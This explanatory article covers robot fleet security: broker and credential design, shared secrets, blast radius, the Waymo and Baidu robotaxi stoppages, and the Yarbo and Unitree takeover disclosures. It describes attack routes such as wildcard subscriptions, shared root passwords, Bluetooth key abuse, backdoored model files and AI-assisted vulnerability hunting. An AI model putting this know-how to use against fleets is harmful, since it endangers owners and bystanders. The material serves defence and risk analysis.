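# How one compromised credential can endanger a whole robot fleet, and what limits the damage

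## How a robot fleet is controlled, and what its credentials open

A robot fleet is a set of robots that depend on one control service, the servers through which a maker or an operator sends the robots tasks, settings and updates and collects their data. The robots can have different owners and locations, so all the vacuum cleaners of one brand in thousands of homes form a fleet, as do forty transport robots in one warehouse. Credentials determine who may direct the robots. A credential is anything that proves a right to connect or to command, such as a password, key, certificate or token. It can give far more access than its issuer intended. Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, reported that DJI's servers accepted a software engineer's token for his own Romo vacuum cleaner as proof that he owned nearly 7,000.

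### From the console to the motors

Makers of home robots mostly keep their message formats private, but there is a public one for transport robots, called VDA 5050. *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026) defines it. This document is a voluntary recommendation that VDA, the German car industry's association, wrote with VDMA, the association of mechanical engineering firms. In it, "fleet control" means the part of the control service that assigns jobs, calculates routes for robots that follow fixed lines, clears traffic jams, decides when a robot charges, and communicates with doors and lifts. The robot works out its position, drives the route, carries out actions such as lifting a load, and keeps reporting its state.

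The operator signs in at the console with a password. The control service checks the password and returns a token, a piece of data that grants specific rights, usually until a set time. The console attaches this token to every later request, so the operator doesn't have to retype the password. An owner's phone app typically works the same way. When the request for the robot with serial number 0001 arrives, the control service must check that the token is genuine and that this account may command robot 0001.

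Fleet control then writes an order, which in VDA's format is a list of points and the stretches that join them. It holds the full route network, including any rules about which robots may use which stretches, and puts into the order only stretches that this robot may use. It does not send the robot the rules. This keeps the robot simple, but the robot cannot check an order against those rules, so it would not reject a well-formed order from somebody else for breaking them.

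The order travels through a message broker, a server that passes messages between robots, apps and the control service and sorts them into named topics. VDA prescribes a protocol called MQTT for this. Fleet control is a client of the broker, so it needs a credential to connect, commonly a key or a certificate, and permission to publish on robot 0001's topic. Because fleet control directs every robot, it normally has permission to publish on every robot's topic.

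Robot 0001 has meanwhile connected to the broker with its own credential. In the cloud company AWS's *Publish/Subscribe policy examples*, devices that use MQTT authenticate with a certificate, while apps that connect over the web sign in through a separate identity service. The robot can also check the broker's certificate to guard against an impostor server. The broker then delivers the order.

The robot does not verify who wrote the order. *7 Security*, from oneM2M (an international standards project for connected machines), sets out a design in which a broker's clients never authenticate one another directly. Each relies on the broker to have checked the others and to route messages properly. OASIS's *MQTT Version 5.0* (2019), the standard that defines the protocol, describes the result as transitive trust among all clients authorized to publish on the same topics. If three programs may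 publish orders for robot 0001, an attacker who steals any one program's credential can send the robot an order.

The last part of a command's path is inside the robot. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on robots that run on large AI models, divides this part into stages: a policy module turns a plan into an action, a kinematic controller turns the action into motion commands that the robot's joints or wheels can physically carry out, and the hardware executes them. These stages concern whether a movement is possible. The control service and the broker have normally already determined who is entitled to request it.

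### What each kind of credential proves

A password works because both sides hold the same secret, so anyone who copies it can use it. Signing keys come in pairs, one private and one public. The robot signs a fresh challenge from the server with its private key, and anyone with the public key can verify the signature, so the private key never has to leave the robot. A certificate is a signed statement that ties a public key to a name, such as a robot's serial number. It is not secret, and a thief who copies it without the private key cannot use it to impersonate the robot.

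Tokens are more like passwords, because whoever holds one can use it unless the designers have tied it to a key. MQTT supports passwords, tokens and certificates. OASIS explains that the password field of a connection request can carry a token, and that a client can instead present a certificate when it sets up the encrypted connection. The server that issues a token may be different from the one that accepts it. *MQTT-TLS profile of ACE* (2022), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, gives the broker the role of "resource server", the machine that holds what the client wants and decides whether to provide it. Such a broker relies on the issuer's tokens, which makes the issuer's signing key valuable.

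### Topics, wildcards and the missing second check

A topic is a label whose levels are separated by slashes. VDA suggests ordering the levels as interface name, major version, manufacturer, serial number and topic name, as in "vda5050/v3/KIT/0001/order". Fleet control publishes on the topics "order" and "instantActions" (actions for immediate execution), and the robot subscribes to them. The robot publishes on "state", and fleet control subscribes to it.

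A subscriber can also use wildcards. A plus sign stands for any value at one level, so a filter with a plus sign in place of the serial number matches the state messages of every robot from that manufacturer. A number sign stands for any number of levels, and a filter of just that sign matches every message on the broker except those on topics that begin with a dollar sign, which brokers reserve for their own use. Wildcards are an ordinary feature, useful to a dispatcher with hundreds of robots. But the standard forbids them in the topic name of a published message, so a sender has to address each robot's topic separately.

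Authentication can therefore succeed while authorisation fails. Authentication checks who is connecting, while authorisation checks what that party may do, and to which robot. If two neighbours own the same model of robot, one might connect to the broker with her own robot's valid credential and then ask for the messages of her neighbour's robot. A broker with a rule for each robot would refuse, but one that only requires clients to be genuine would deliver them. With the second kind of broker, as the drone news site DroneXL (2026) put it, "a single authenticated client can subscribe to everything".

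The protocol does not require brokers to prevent this. OASIS recommends controlling what a client may publish and read after it connects, and suggests limiting very broad filters, but this advice is in a chapter that is explicitly non-binding. VDA leaves security to the broker's configuration and does not cover it further. A maker can therefore comply fully with both documents and still run a broker with no rule for individual robots.

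A rule that limits each robot to its own topics is easy to write. In one of AWS's sample policies, a device registered as "thing1" may publish only on "sensor/device/thing1" and read only from "command/device/thing1". The policy contains a placeholder for the name, which the service fills in from the connected device's registry entry, so the same policy works for the whole fleet. The restriction works only if each device connects under its own name, so AWS's *Thing policy examples* include a condition that the certificate in use belongs to the registered device. A procedure in oneM2M's *7.4 Authorization by the MQTT Server* likewise has the broker approve subscriptions to topics that contain the client's own identifier. An asterisk in an AWS policy can easily loosen the rule, because it matches any combination of characters and, unlike the plus sign in MQTT, does not stop at the next slash.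 AWS warns that it can give devices more privileges than they need.

### Where AI sits in the chain

Gong and colleagues describe vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into actions, and so cover both the planning and the policy stage. Such a model can run on the robot, which then doesn't need a network message for each movement. In that case, security depends on which model file the robot holds and who may replace it.

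A language model in the cloud can also plan a robot's actions. In *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026) analysed a ground robot controlled this way on paper. The user types a task into an interface on a nearby server. Software there adds a description of the scene and sends both to an outside company's language model. A program called the orchestrator then translates the returned plan into commands and sends them to the robot by radio. They counted six places where data crosses into or out of a protected zone, and treated the language model's output as advice that might be wrong or unsafe. They also found that nothing independently checks the meaning of a request before commands go to the motors, so a person with a stolen operator login could ask for something harmful in plain language. Their analysis covers only one robot, so it does not show what happens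 when one planner serves a fleet.

The third place is the dispatcher. VDA lists what fleet control must do but does not specify the algorithms for routing and priorities, so an operator may use conventional optimisation or a learned model. Nagaraja and colleagues also cite research that uses a language model in swarm coordination. Any dispatcher needs authority over all the robots it dispatches. If the dispatcher is an AI system, its account is a fleet-wide credential, and anyone who can steer its decisions can use that authority without stealing the credential.

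Engineers can keep some functions outside the AI model's control, wherever the model runs. Juraj Janosik, who heads AI at the security company ESET, argued in Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* that emergency stops, collision avoidance and operating limits should stay under fixed, deterministic control. He said the AI may choose how to do a task, "but it should never decide whether fundamental safety rules apply".

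### Four forms of shared authority

Shared authority is any credential, permission, model or update channel that lets whoever controls it affect many robots. According to Computer Weekly, stolen credentials, the management console, cloud services and the update channel are easier ways in than the robot itself, which is rarely the entry point. Janosik argues that an attacker gains far more from these than from a single robot because they may give influence over many devices at once. The article gives no incident count to support this, but the reasoning follows from the path a command takes to the robots. Four forms of shared authority recur, and they fail in different ways.

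- The same secret in every robot. A maker puts one password or key into the software of a whole product line, which makes production and repair simpler. Anyone who extracts it from a robot they bought has the secret of all the others.
- A server permission that covers every robot. Each robot or owner may have a separate credential, and the broker or control service still fails to ask which robot the credential is for. The neighbours' broker above is an example. The fault lies in a rule on the server, so the maker can often correct it without touching a robot.
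- An administrator account or a token-issuing key. Some people and programs need power over the whole fleet, and here the permission is working as designed when a thief uses it. An administrator's password gives the thief that one account. With a key that signs tokens, the thief can write new tokens for any account, and servers that check only the signature will accept them.
- A common model or update. Robots that download the same software or the same AI model will all run whatever is in it. Nobody has to send a command afterwards. Gong and colleagues give the case of a model file with a hidden backdoor, which can influence the later stages and eventually set off unsafe movement.

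Giving up all four would make a fleet much harder to manage. Computer Weekly calls this an uncomfortable trade-off, because the central view of all devices and the over-the-air updates used to manage thousands of robots are also what an attacker would want. Of the four, only the secret shared by every robot looks like something a maker could do without.

### Blast radius

The blast radius of a compromise is the set of robots and functions that it can reach. A useful description covers how many robots it can affect, which functions, for how long, and how close together in time.

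The danger of a stolen credential depends on what it lets someone do, as well as on the number of robots it reaches, which is the figure headlines report. Access to the battery level of ten thousand robots is less serious than the ability to drive ten heavy ones. Under AWS's sample policy, someone who steals the private key and certificate of "thing1" can publish false sensor data in its name and read the commands meant for it. The thief cannot send commands, even to "thing1", because the policy lets that credential only read the command topic. By contrast, fleet control's credential in the warehouse reaches every robot and can set all of them moving.

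An intruder's access lasts from the theft until the credential expires, someone revokes it (cancels it early), or the maker repairs the fault. Cutting off the intruder does not by itself halt a robot already under way, because under VDA's rules a robot that loses its connection to the broker keeps its order and continues to the last point that fleet control has released. A connection can also stay open after its credential stops being valid if the broker checks the credential only at the start. OASIS notes that servers may require clients to authenticate again periodically.

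Whether an attack affects all the robots at once depends partly on the channel. One wildcard subscription receives messages from every robot at once. Orders must be sent to each robot separately, though a program can send many in quick succession. A bad update affects each robot when it is installed. The whole fleet may install it overnight, or over several weeks if the maker releases it in stages and stops at the first sign of trouble.

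## Why shared authority turns one theft into many incidents at once

Suppose, for illustration, that a fleet has 1,000 robots and that each robot has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of somebody extracting its stored secrets. The damage from an extraction depends heavily on what each secret gives access to.

### One chance of theft, three arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, each robot has its own secret, which works only for that robot. If N is the number of robots and p is the chance of theft for each one in a year, the expected loss (the average over many such years) is Np, or 1 robot a year. In about 37% of years nobody would steal anything, and the chance of losing ten or more robots in a year is roughly one in ten million.

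If the maker stores one secret in all the robots, as the yard-robot company Yarbo did with a password, a thief who gets into any robot can command the whole fleet. The fleet stays safe only if no robot's secret is stolen, which has a probability of (1 − p)^N. The chance of losing the fleet is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N, about 63%, and the expected loss is about 632 robots.

A central credential, such as an administrator's account, gives access to all 1,000 robots. If a thief has a chance p = 0.001 of obtaining it in a given year, and we ignore theft of the robots' own secrets, the expected loss is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 robot, the same as with separate secrets. But the operator loses either no robots or all 1,000, so the standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, is about 32 robots, compared with about 1 for separate secrets.

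| Arrangement | Chance of any loss in a year | Robots that one theft opens | Expected loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate secret in each robot | 63% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same secret in every robot | 63% | 1,000 | 632 | 482 |
| One central credential | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | 32 |

If one secret opens the whole fleet, a single theft loses 1,000 robots instead of 1. If every robot also stores that secret, thieves have 1,000 places to steal it from, and the chance of losing the fleet rises from 0.1% to 63%. A central credential avoids the extra places, but its chance of theft won't equal that of a single robot's secret. The expected loss falls to a tenth of a robot if the central credential is a tenth as likely to be stolen, and rises to 10 robots if it is ten times as likely, perhaps because thieves can try for it over the internet.

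An operator would also learn very little about this risk from experience. With a central credential, the chance of a theft in ten years is about 1%, so ten years without a theft are almost no evidence about whether the yearly chance is one in a thousand or one in ten thousand. But if a hundred companies ran fleets like this one, the chance that at least one of them lost everything in a given year would be nearly 10%.

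### Shared causes and the beta factor

The calculation assumes that every robot has the same p and that thefts are independent, meaning that success with one robot does not change the chance of success with the next. The calculation for the hundred companies assumes the same. Independence is doubtful for robots of one model, because a method that opens one will probably open the others. If each robot has its own secret, a large loss is therefore more likely than the calculation gives. If the robots share one secret, the true chance of theft could be lower or higher than 63%. It is lower if the design resists extraction, because it does so in all 1,000 robots. It can be higher if the design is weak, because one determined person who buys a robot can extract the secret, however many the maker has sold.

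Reliability engineers face the same problem with backup pumps and generators. One tool they use is the common-cause beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause which disables all the similar components together. If two pumps each have a one in a thousand chance of failing, and their failures are independent, the chance of losing both is one in a million. With a beta of 0.1, the chance that a shared cause disables both is one in ten thousand, so losing both is about a hundred times more likely.

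In the robot fleet, a beta of 0 corresponds to separate secrets and a beta of 1 to the central credential. At a beta of 0.1, the expected loss is still 1 robot, but the standard deviation is about 10. So even when nine tenths of the risk is separate, the shared tenth can cause most of the variation in losses. This is why adding more robots of the same kind gives little protection.

The standard model works less well against an adversary. Engineers estimate beta from records of past failures, which makes sense for floods and faulty batches but less so for thieves, who choose their targets. Md Nur reports in *How one breached AI robot can disrupt an entire fleet* that ESET's Juraj Janosik expects attackers to take the most efficient and scalable path. If he is right, a maker that hardens its individual robots may push attackers towards the control service. Beta would then rise as p fell, but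 the standard model holds beta fixed. The model also describes parts that stop working, not robots that work perfectly but follow an attacker's orders at a time the attacker chose. It also leaves out the effect of copying a secret into more robots, because beta only divides up a given p, while copying raises the chance of theft itself.

### When the incidents arrive together

Losing 1,000 robots once is worse than losing one robot 1,000 times, partly because the robots have to queue for recovery. A company might have ten recovery crews, each of which needs half an hour to deal with one stopped robot. If 1,000 robots stop on different days, each is out of action for half an hour, for a total of 500 robot-hours. If they all stop at once, the crews clear 20 an hour, the last robot is out of action for 50 hours, and the total is about 25,000 robot-hours, fifty times as many.

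Shared authority can also exhaust an operator's spare robots. With separate secrets, an operator with five spares would run short in about 6 years out of 10,000. With a shared secret, one theft can take out the whole fleet, and no affordable stock of spares covers that loss. Janosik told Md Nur that most organisations can absorb the loss of one device, but that trouble begins when many systems depend on the same software or management layer. Operators may also have to take healthy robots out of service while they find out which ones an intruder reached. That can be slow because the evidence is spread across system logs, network activity, software updates and outside AI services.

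On roads, stopped vehicles also get in one another's way. Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, modelled an attacker disabling many connected cars at once on a three-lane road, using standard equations for how drivers follow one another and change lanes. After 100 simulated seconds, they stopped a random selection of cars and let the others try to get past. They varied the traffic from 1 to 150 cars per kilometre of lane, and the stopped share from none to all. Traffic halted in about 85% of the runs and continued much more slowly in the rest. The 85% is an average over all these settings, including those where nearly every car stops, so it is not the chance that a real attack would close a road.

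Their formula for the chance that a road is blocked is more informative. Two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes form a barrier if their centres are less than 14 metres apart, because a third car cannot steer between them. If the road has length L and s is 14 metres, the chance that one randomly placed pair forms a barrier is q = (s/L)(2 − s/L), or about 2.8% for a one-kilometre road. If n cars stop in each lane of a two-lane road, there are n² such pairs, and the chance that at least one forms a barrier is 1 − (1 − q)^(n²). Over one kilometre, this gives 22% for 3 stopped cars per lane, 64% for 6 and 98% for 12. Vivek and colleagues give about 60% for 6. With more lanes, a barrier needs a car in every lane. The formula closely matched both their simulations and the recorded positions of real drivers.

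Timing matters so much because closing a two-lane road takes at least two stopped cars, and the number of possible pairs grows roughly as the square of the number of cars stopped at once. If the same cars broke down on separate days, and a tow truck removed each before the next one stopped, no pair would form.

Vivek and colleagues then applied the formula to a street map of Manhattan. They blocked streets at random, using the probability from the formula, and checked which intersections drivers could still travel between. At about 13 stopped cars per kilometre of lane, or about 30% of all cars in moderate traffic, the network broke into separate pieces and access to hospitals and fire stations fell sharply. Each of the four largest manufacturers accounted for roughly 10% of vehicles registered in New York State. In the model, a rush-hour attack on any one of these manufacturers had a more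 than 40% chance of splitting the street network, and an attack on two had a more than 95% chance.

One proposal is to divide connected cars among separate communication networks, much as an operator can divide a robot fleet into cells. With 20 networks that each serve 5% of the cars, a break-in at one would leave the chance of a citywide split below 10%. This depends on the networks being separate in practice. If one administrator account managed all 20, stealing its credential would again give the thief access to every car.

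The formula covers only the moment right after the attack and leaves out the queues that build up later. *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks*, a 2020 follow-up, simulated jams spreading from the blocked vehicles through a street grid, so the first model probably understates the later disruption. Vivek and colleagues say that no large attack has happened that they could check their predictions against.

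### Robotaxis that stopped without an attacker

Two robotaxi fleets have, however, stopped in large numbers for other reasons. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog and delayed replies. The remote staff were a shared resource that ran short, as the ten recovery crews did.

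Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that city officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the number of cars was probably lower because one car can stop several times. For comparison, Fortune (2025) mentions dozens of reports of stopped robotaxis that the city's transport and fire chiefs had raised in the months before a state approval.

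People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, according to SFCTA. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. According to *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, the Ukrainian site GSMinfo's summary of public records that the magazine Fast Company examined, emergency calls rose by 40%, and dispatchers rang Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the line. The blackout would have increased emergency calls even without robotaxis, so only the calls to Waymo are clearly due to the fleet.

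Some of the robotaxis also blocked each other. According to a comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, crews may have to free particular cars before others can move, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent. Outsiders can't easily judge how far Waymo was from coping, because its representatives declined to tell the city how many remote operators it has relative to the size of its fleet.

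On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, though there are no reports of a citywide blackout. Police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said 100 cars or more had stopped, and local media reported passengers stuck for nearly two hours, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts the local fleet at more than 1,000 cars, so a tenth of it may have been enough to cause this disruption.

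The police reported no injuries, though Wang Zhen's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* mentions videos of other vehicles that had rear-ended stopped cars. Help was also hard to get. One passenger said the emergency button repeatedly cut him off and that he called the helpline more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

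The stoppage is well documented, but its cause remains unclear. Police suspected a system failure. A commentary on the same news site, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日*, says the cars lost their connection to the cloud and followed a rule to stop where they were. Baidu had not published the cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). If the commentary is right, a fallback that is reasonable for one car became a hazard when many cars used it at once. The commentary adds that a draft national standard would require cars to handle a lost connection by themselves.

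After the failure that evening, Apollo Go carried no passengers in Wuhan for about four months, and it returned in August to only three districts. Regulators also suspended new licences for autonomous vehicles across mainland China, as S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* reports, so Baidu's failure affected other companies too.

Both stoppages involved far fewer cars than it takes to disconnect a city's streets in the 2019 model. In that model, Manhattan's streets as a whole stayed connected with up to about 2,500 disabled cars, although in one random run that many cars blocked over 70% of the roads in the area just south of Central Park. The harm in San Francisco and Wuhan came from local blockages and overloaded helpers, and a hundred cars can be enough to cause both. An attacker could also choose to stop the cars at rush hour or around a hospital, and the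 two accidents don't show how much worse that would be.

### Repairing every robot at once

The best argument for central control is that it lets the maker reach as many robots as a thief could. During the San Francisco outage, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. It later sent the whole fleet an update with information about power cuts. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told the city's hearing that the company can now notify the fleet of a regional outage, so cars at traffic lights without power don't need to contact remote staff. When Waymo recalled its cars over how they handled closed lanes and police-controlled junctions, it updated their software and kept them in service, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Without central control, a maker would have to visit every robot or rely on every owner to install the repair.

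In the fleet of 1,000 robots with separate secrets, the first theft reveals a weakness, the maker fixes it everywhere, and the other 999 robots are no longer exposed to it. This protection depends on the thefts coming one at a time and on somebody noticing the first. When a single theft gives access to the whole fleet, no robots are left to protect, and a repair can only shorten the intrusion.

Repairs are also slower than attacks. Janosik told Md Nur that where safety is at stake, operators usually have to plan, stage and verify a patch before the whole fleet gets it. A thief has no reason to take these precautions. A repair can also fail to fix the problem. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in May and issued an update after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, but that another later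 drove into a flooded street in Atlanta.

An update cannot reach a robot that has lost its connection, as may have happened in Wuhan, and it cannot physically move a stopped car out of a junction. If the thief has taken the administrator account that controls updates, the maker must recover that account before it can send a fix.

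## The same secret stored in every robot

If every robot stores the same secret, an attacker who extracts it from one robot exposes the whole fleet. The secret is therefore only as safe as the copy that is easiest to extract, which may be in an old model or a second-hand robot. If the maker's phone app also contains the secret, an attacker can extract it from any download of the app without buying a robot. Encrypting the stored secret adds limited protection, because a robot that uses the secret normally also holds what it needs to decrypt it.

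Replacing a leaked secret is slow, and the delay depends on whether the control service or the robot checks it. If the service checks it, the maker has to send every robot a new secret and then make the service reject the old one. Rejecting the old one immediately cuts off robots that have not updated yet, while waiting lets the thief keep using it. If the robot checks the secret, as with a password for logging in to the robot itself, the service cannot block the old one. Each robot then accepts the leaked password until it is updated, which for a mower left unplugged in a shed over the winter means until spring.

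### Yarbo's yard robots

Yarbo's robots weigh about 90 kilograms, drive on tank treads and can carry mower blades or a snow blower. Each contains a Linux computer. In May 2026 Andreas Makris, a security researcher in Germany, published evidence that all the robots had the same root password, which gives full control of that computer. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7414* (2026), the Spanish cybersecurity agency's entry for this flaw, describes the credentials as identical on all devices with the same firmware and impossible for owners to change. Makris told Hollister (2026), for The Verge article *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower*, that owners could set a new password, though the next firmware update would restore the old one.

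A root password is of little use to someone abroad who cannot connect to the robot. But Yarbo had built a tunnel that let its support staff log in to robots remotely. According to Makris, Yarbo installed it on every robot, owners could not disable it, and it "is actively restored if removed". A different shared secret gave access to the message broker. The security company ZeroPath writes that every copy of Yarbo's app contained the same broker username and password, and that the broker did not check which robots a client was entitled to follow. One wildcard subscription would have returned the location and serial number of every connected robot.

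Makris showed Hollister a map of about 5,400 robots in the United States and Europe, and said he was tracking more than 11,000 worldwide. While Hollister watched by video, Makris took over a robot that was mowing a field in upstate New York and steered it with an onscreen joystick. He also retrieved owners' email addresses, Wi-Fi passwords and home coordinates. Hollister drove to one of the addresses, and the owner confirmed that the passwords were his.

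In the last test, another owner, Matt Petach, let Makris drive his robot from nearly 6,000 miles away. Hollister lay down in its path while it drove in reverse with its blades off. The robot climbed onto him and pinned him to the ground until Makris moved it away. No safety mechanism stopped it, but the test did not show how the robot behaves when it drives forwards.

This was a researcher's demonstration, not an attack, and Makris claimed more than he showed. Hollister describes him controlling two robots; the figure of 11,000 is how many he could track. Makris also said an intruder can remotely release the emergency stop, but Hollister did not report testing this. Still, it is reasonable to infer that the rest of the fleet was exposed, because every robot had the same password and Yarbo accepted the core findings.

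Yarbo did not accept the findings at first. It had told Makris that his robot was "completely secure", and he could find no security contact at the company. He then published without giving Yarbo time to fix the problem, which researchers generally avoid. In a statement the next day, Yarbo (2026) called the core technical findings accurate and said it had temporarily disabled the tunnels and reset the root passwords. Its co-founder Kenneth Kohlmann asked owners to connect their robots to the internet for a security update. Owners could keep a robot offline without losing their warranty, but they would have to connect it briefly to receive the update.

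Yarbo replaced the shared secrets in stages. In its first progress report, it said it had invalidated the old root credentials, revoked the shared credentials for the tunnels and removed the fixed ones from the app, but was still building a system with separate credentials for each robot. In the second, it said each robot now uses its own certificate to obtain short-lived credentials, and users and devices can exchange messages only with robots they own or have permission to use. These changes require firmware 3.13.11 and version 3.18.6 of the app.

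If the new system works as Yarbo describes it, a thief who opens one robot gets access to that robot only. But Yarbo does not mention any outside test. It also does not say how many robots have installed the new firmware, or whether the broker now refuses the old shared login. If the broker still accepts that login to support robots that have not updated, someone who copied it in May could still connect, and only the new ownership rules would limit what they could do.

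Yarbo also kept remote diagnostics, which are useful to owners of a heavy machine that few shops can repair. Under the model it announced in May, only authorised employees may connect, and only after the owner agrees. Yarbo would introduce logging gradually. How well the consent requirement protects owners depends on where consent is checked. If only Yarbo's servers check it, someone who takes over those servers can connect without it. A robot that requires a confirmation signed by the owner's phone would still refuse the connection.

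### Unitree's Bluetooth key

Unitree makes robot dogs and humanoids. To put a new robot on a Wi-Fi network, the owner's phone sends it the network's name and password over Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio link. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that Unitree used encryption keys fixed in the firmware to authenticate the phone. The robot accepted any sender that could encrypt one particular word with those keys. Makris published the keys in July 2025. That September, he and Kevin Finisterre disclosed the whole weakness under the name UniPwn, including a second flaw that let commands hidden in the Wi-Fi details run as root.

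More than one product used the same key. *CVE-2025-35027*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists two robot dogs, the Go2 and B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and H1, as sharing firmware that contains the command flaw. A person who studied a robot dog could therefore learn how to break into a humanoid. The researchers first contacted Unitree in May and say it stopped replying in July. On 29 September the company announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

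Makris and Finisterre also called the flaw "wormable", meaning that a compromised robot could scan for others in radio range and take them over automatically, without the maker's servers. Their published example only rebooted a robot and did not demonstrate this spread.

In August 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, used new flaws in the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid, to make one compromised robot take over another. Both The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) and Xakep's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) note that he tried this with only two robots in one room. He reproduced the flaws themselves on four. Nobody has publicly shown a longer chain, and Laflamme's work, like UniPwn, was research rather than an attack.

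His findings also show that giving each robot a separate key is not enough. Each robot he examined had its own Bluetooth key, which a nearby stranger could obtain only in encrypted form. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) explains that Unitree's cloud service would decrypt the key for anyone with a free Unitree account, without checking that the robot belonged to that account. For an attacker, this was nearly as convenient as a universal key.

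It was much easier to repair, however. By early August Unitree had added an ownership check to the cloud service, which blocked Laflamme's method for every robot at once. An attacker now needs an account linked to the target robot, or a key obtained earlier. UniPwn's fixed keys could not be corrected on a server, so every robot needed new firmware.

The remaining G1 flaws are also in firmware, but it is less certain that they have been fixed. In late August, The Hacker News could not identify a fixed version. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Laflamme says Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it reportedly blocks the attack, but he has not tested it.

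### What sets the speed of robot-to-robot spread

A simple model from epidemiology gives a rough estimate of how fast such a worm could spread. Suppose a compromised robot comes into range of c others per day, each encounter leads to a takeover with probability p, and somebody cleans the robot after T days on average. Early on, when nearly every robot it meets is still uncompromised, it compromises an average of R = cpT others. If R is below 1, the outbreak dies out after reaching an average of 1/(1 − R) robots, including the first. If R is above 1, the number of compromised robots can grow exponentially, doubling every ln 2/(cp − 1/T) days.

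The same flaw can be much more dangerous where robots meet more often. As a made-up example, let p be one half and T be ten days. In a warehouse where each robot passes ten others a day, R is 50 and the number of compromised robots doubles about every 3.4 hours. In a fleet of 100, half would be compromised within a day. If the robots instead belong to private owners across a suburb and meet another of the same kind once every ten days, R is 0.5, and the outbreak compromises two robots on average before it ends.

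The model assumes that robots mix freely. Robots that stay in separate buildings form clusters, and a worm can't leave a cluster unless someone carries a robot across. If a dozen humanoids stand permanently in one laboratory, the number of encounters hardly matters, because the spread is limited by how long each takeover takes. At ten minutes per takeover, with every compromised robot attacking one other at a time, all twelve would be compromised within 40 minutes.

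Operators can influence both p and T. In IEEE Spectrum, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, advised Unitree owners to disable Bluetooth, which brings p close to zero for the Bluetooth route. Prompt cleaning shortens T, but Makris warned that an intruder could block new firmware without the owner noticing, which would lengthen T. Unitree's cloud repair lowered p everywhere for Laflamme's method, which needed the cloud service to release the key.

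An attack through the internet isn't limited by radio range. In a talk abstract published by CCC, the German hackers' association, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao say that a flaw in Unitree's cloud management let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. If they are right, an attacker could reach all of those robots without a worm.

### When AI does the searching

Makris, Finisterre and Laflamme are skilled, and Laflamme spent about three months on the G1. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) reports that CAI, an AI tool for security testing, found 38 vulnerabilities in three consumer robotics products, 30 of them critical or high in severity. Nine of the 38 were in the Neomow, a robot mower from Hookii, and four of those were critical.

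In a security assessment, CAI got into the mower through a debugging interface and found the login for Hookii's message broker in a file. Every robot in the fleet stored the same login. The broker's administration account still had its factory password. Using that account, CAI listed 267 connected robots and confirmed that it could send commands to any of them. The mower also has a mobile data connection, so isolating it on a separate Wi-Fi network, a common precaution, does not block this route.

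Finding a login in a readable file or an unchanged factory password doesn't take unusual skill. AI probably changes which products people bother to examine. CAI listed about a fortieth as many robots as Makris tracked at Yarbo, and an expert might not spend weeks on so few. If software can do most of the work, small and obscure fleets lose whatever protection they had from attracting little interest.

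Findings outside robotics support this. Tom's Hardware's *Vulnerability could let hacker hijack electric trailer braking system remotely via Bluetooth* reports that two researchers used Anthropic's model Claude to take apart the Android app of a trailer-brake controller, then confirmed that anyone nearby could apply the brakes. People extract logins hidden in apps the same way. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that in a test by Anthropic, Claude found 11 of 21 known past software bugs without hints. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities in October 2026 and credited AI-driven searching for the volume. These figures don't measure the cost of finding a flaw, but they strongly suggest that it is falling.

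Makers can use the same tools, and searching their own firmware for embedded passwords before a product goes on sale should take little effort. Fixing the flaws is harder. A group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON launched a database in December 2026. Of its 255 entries on robot flaws, only 127, about half, had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% for AI software. Some of the other robot flaws may have undocumented fixes. Even so, if half the flaws found stay unfixed, easier searches help attackers more than owners.

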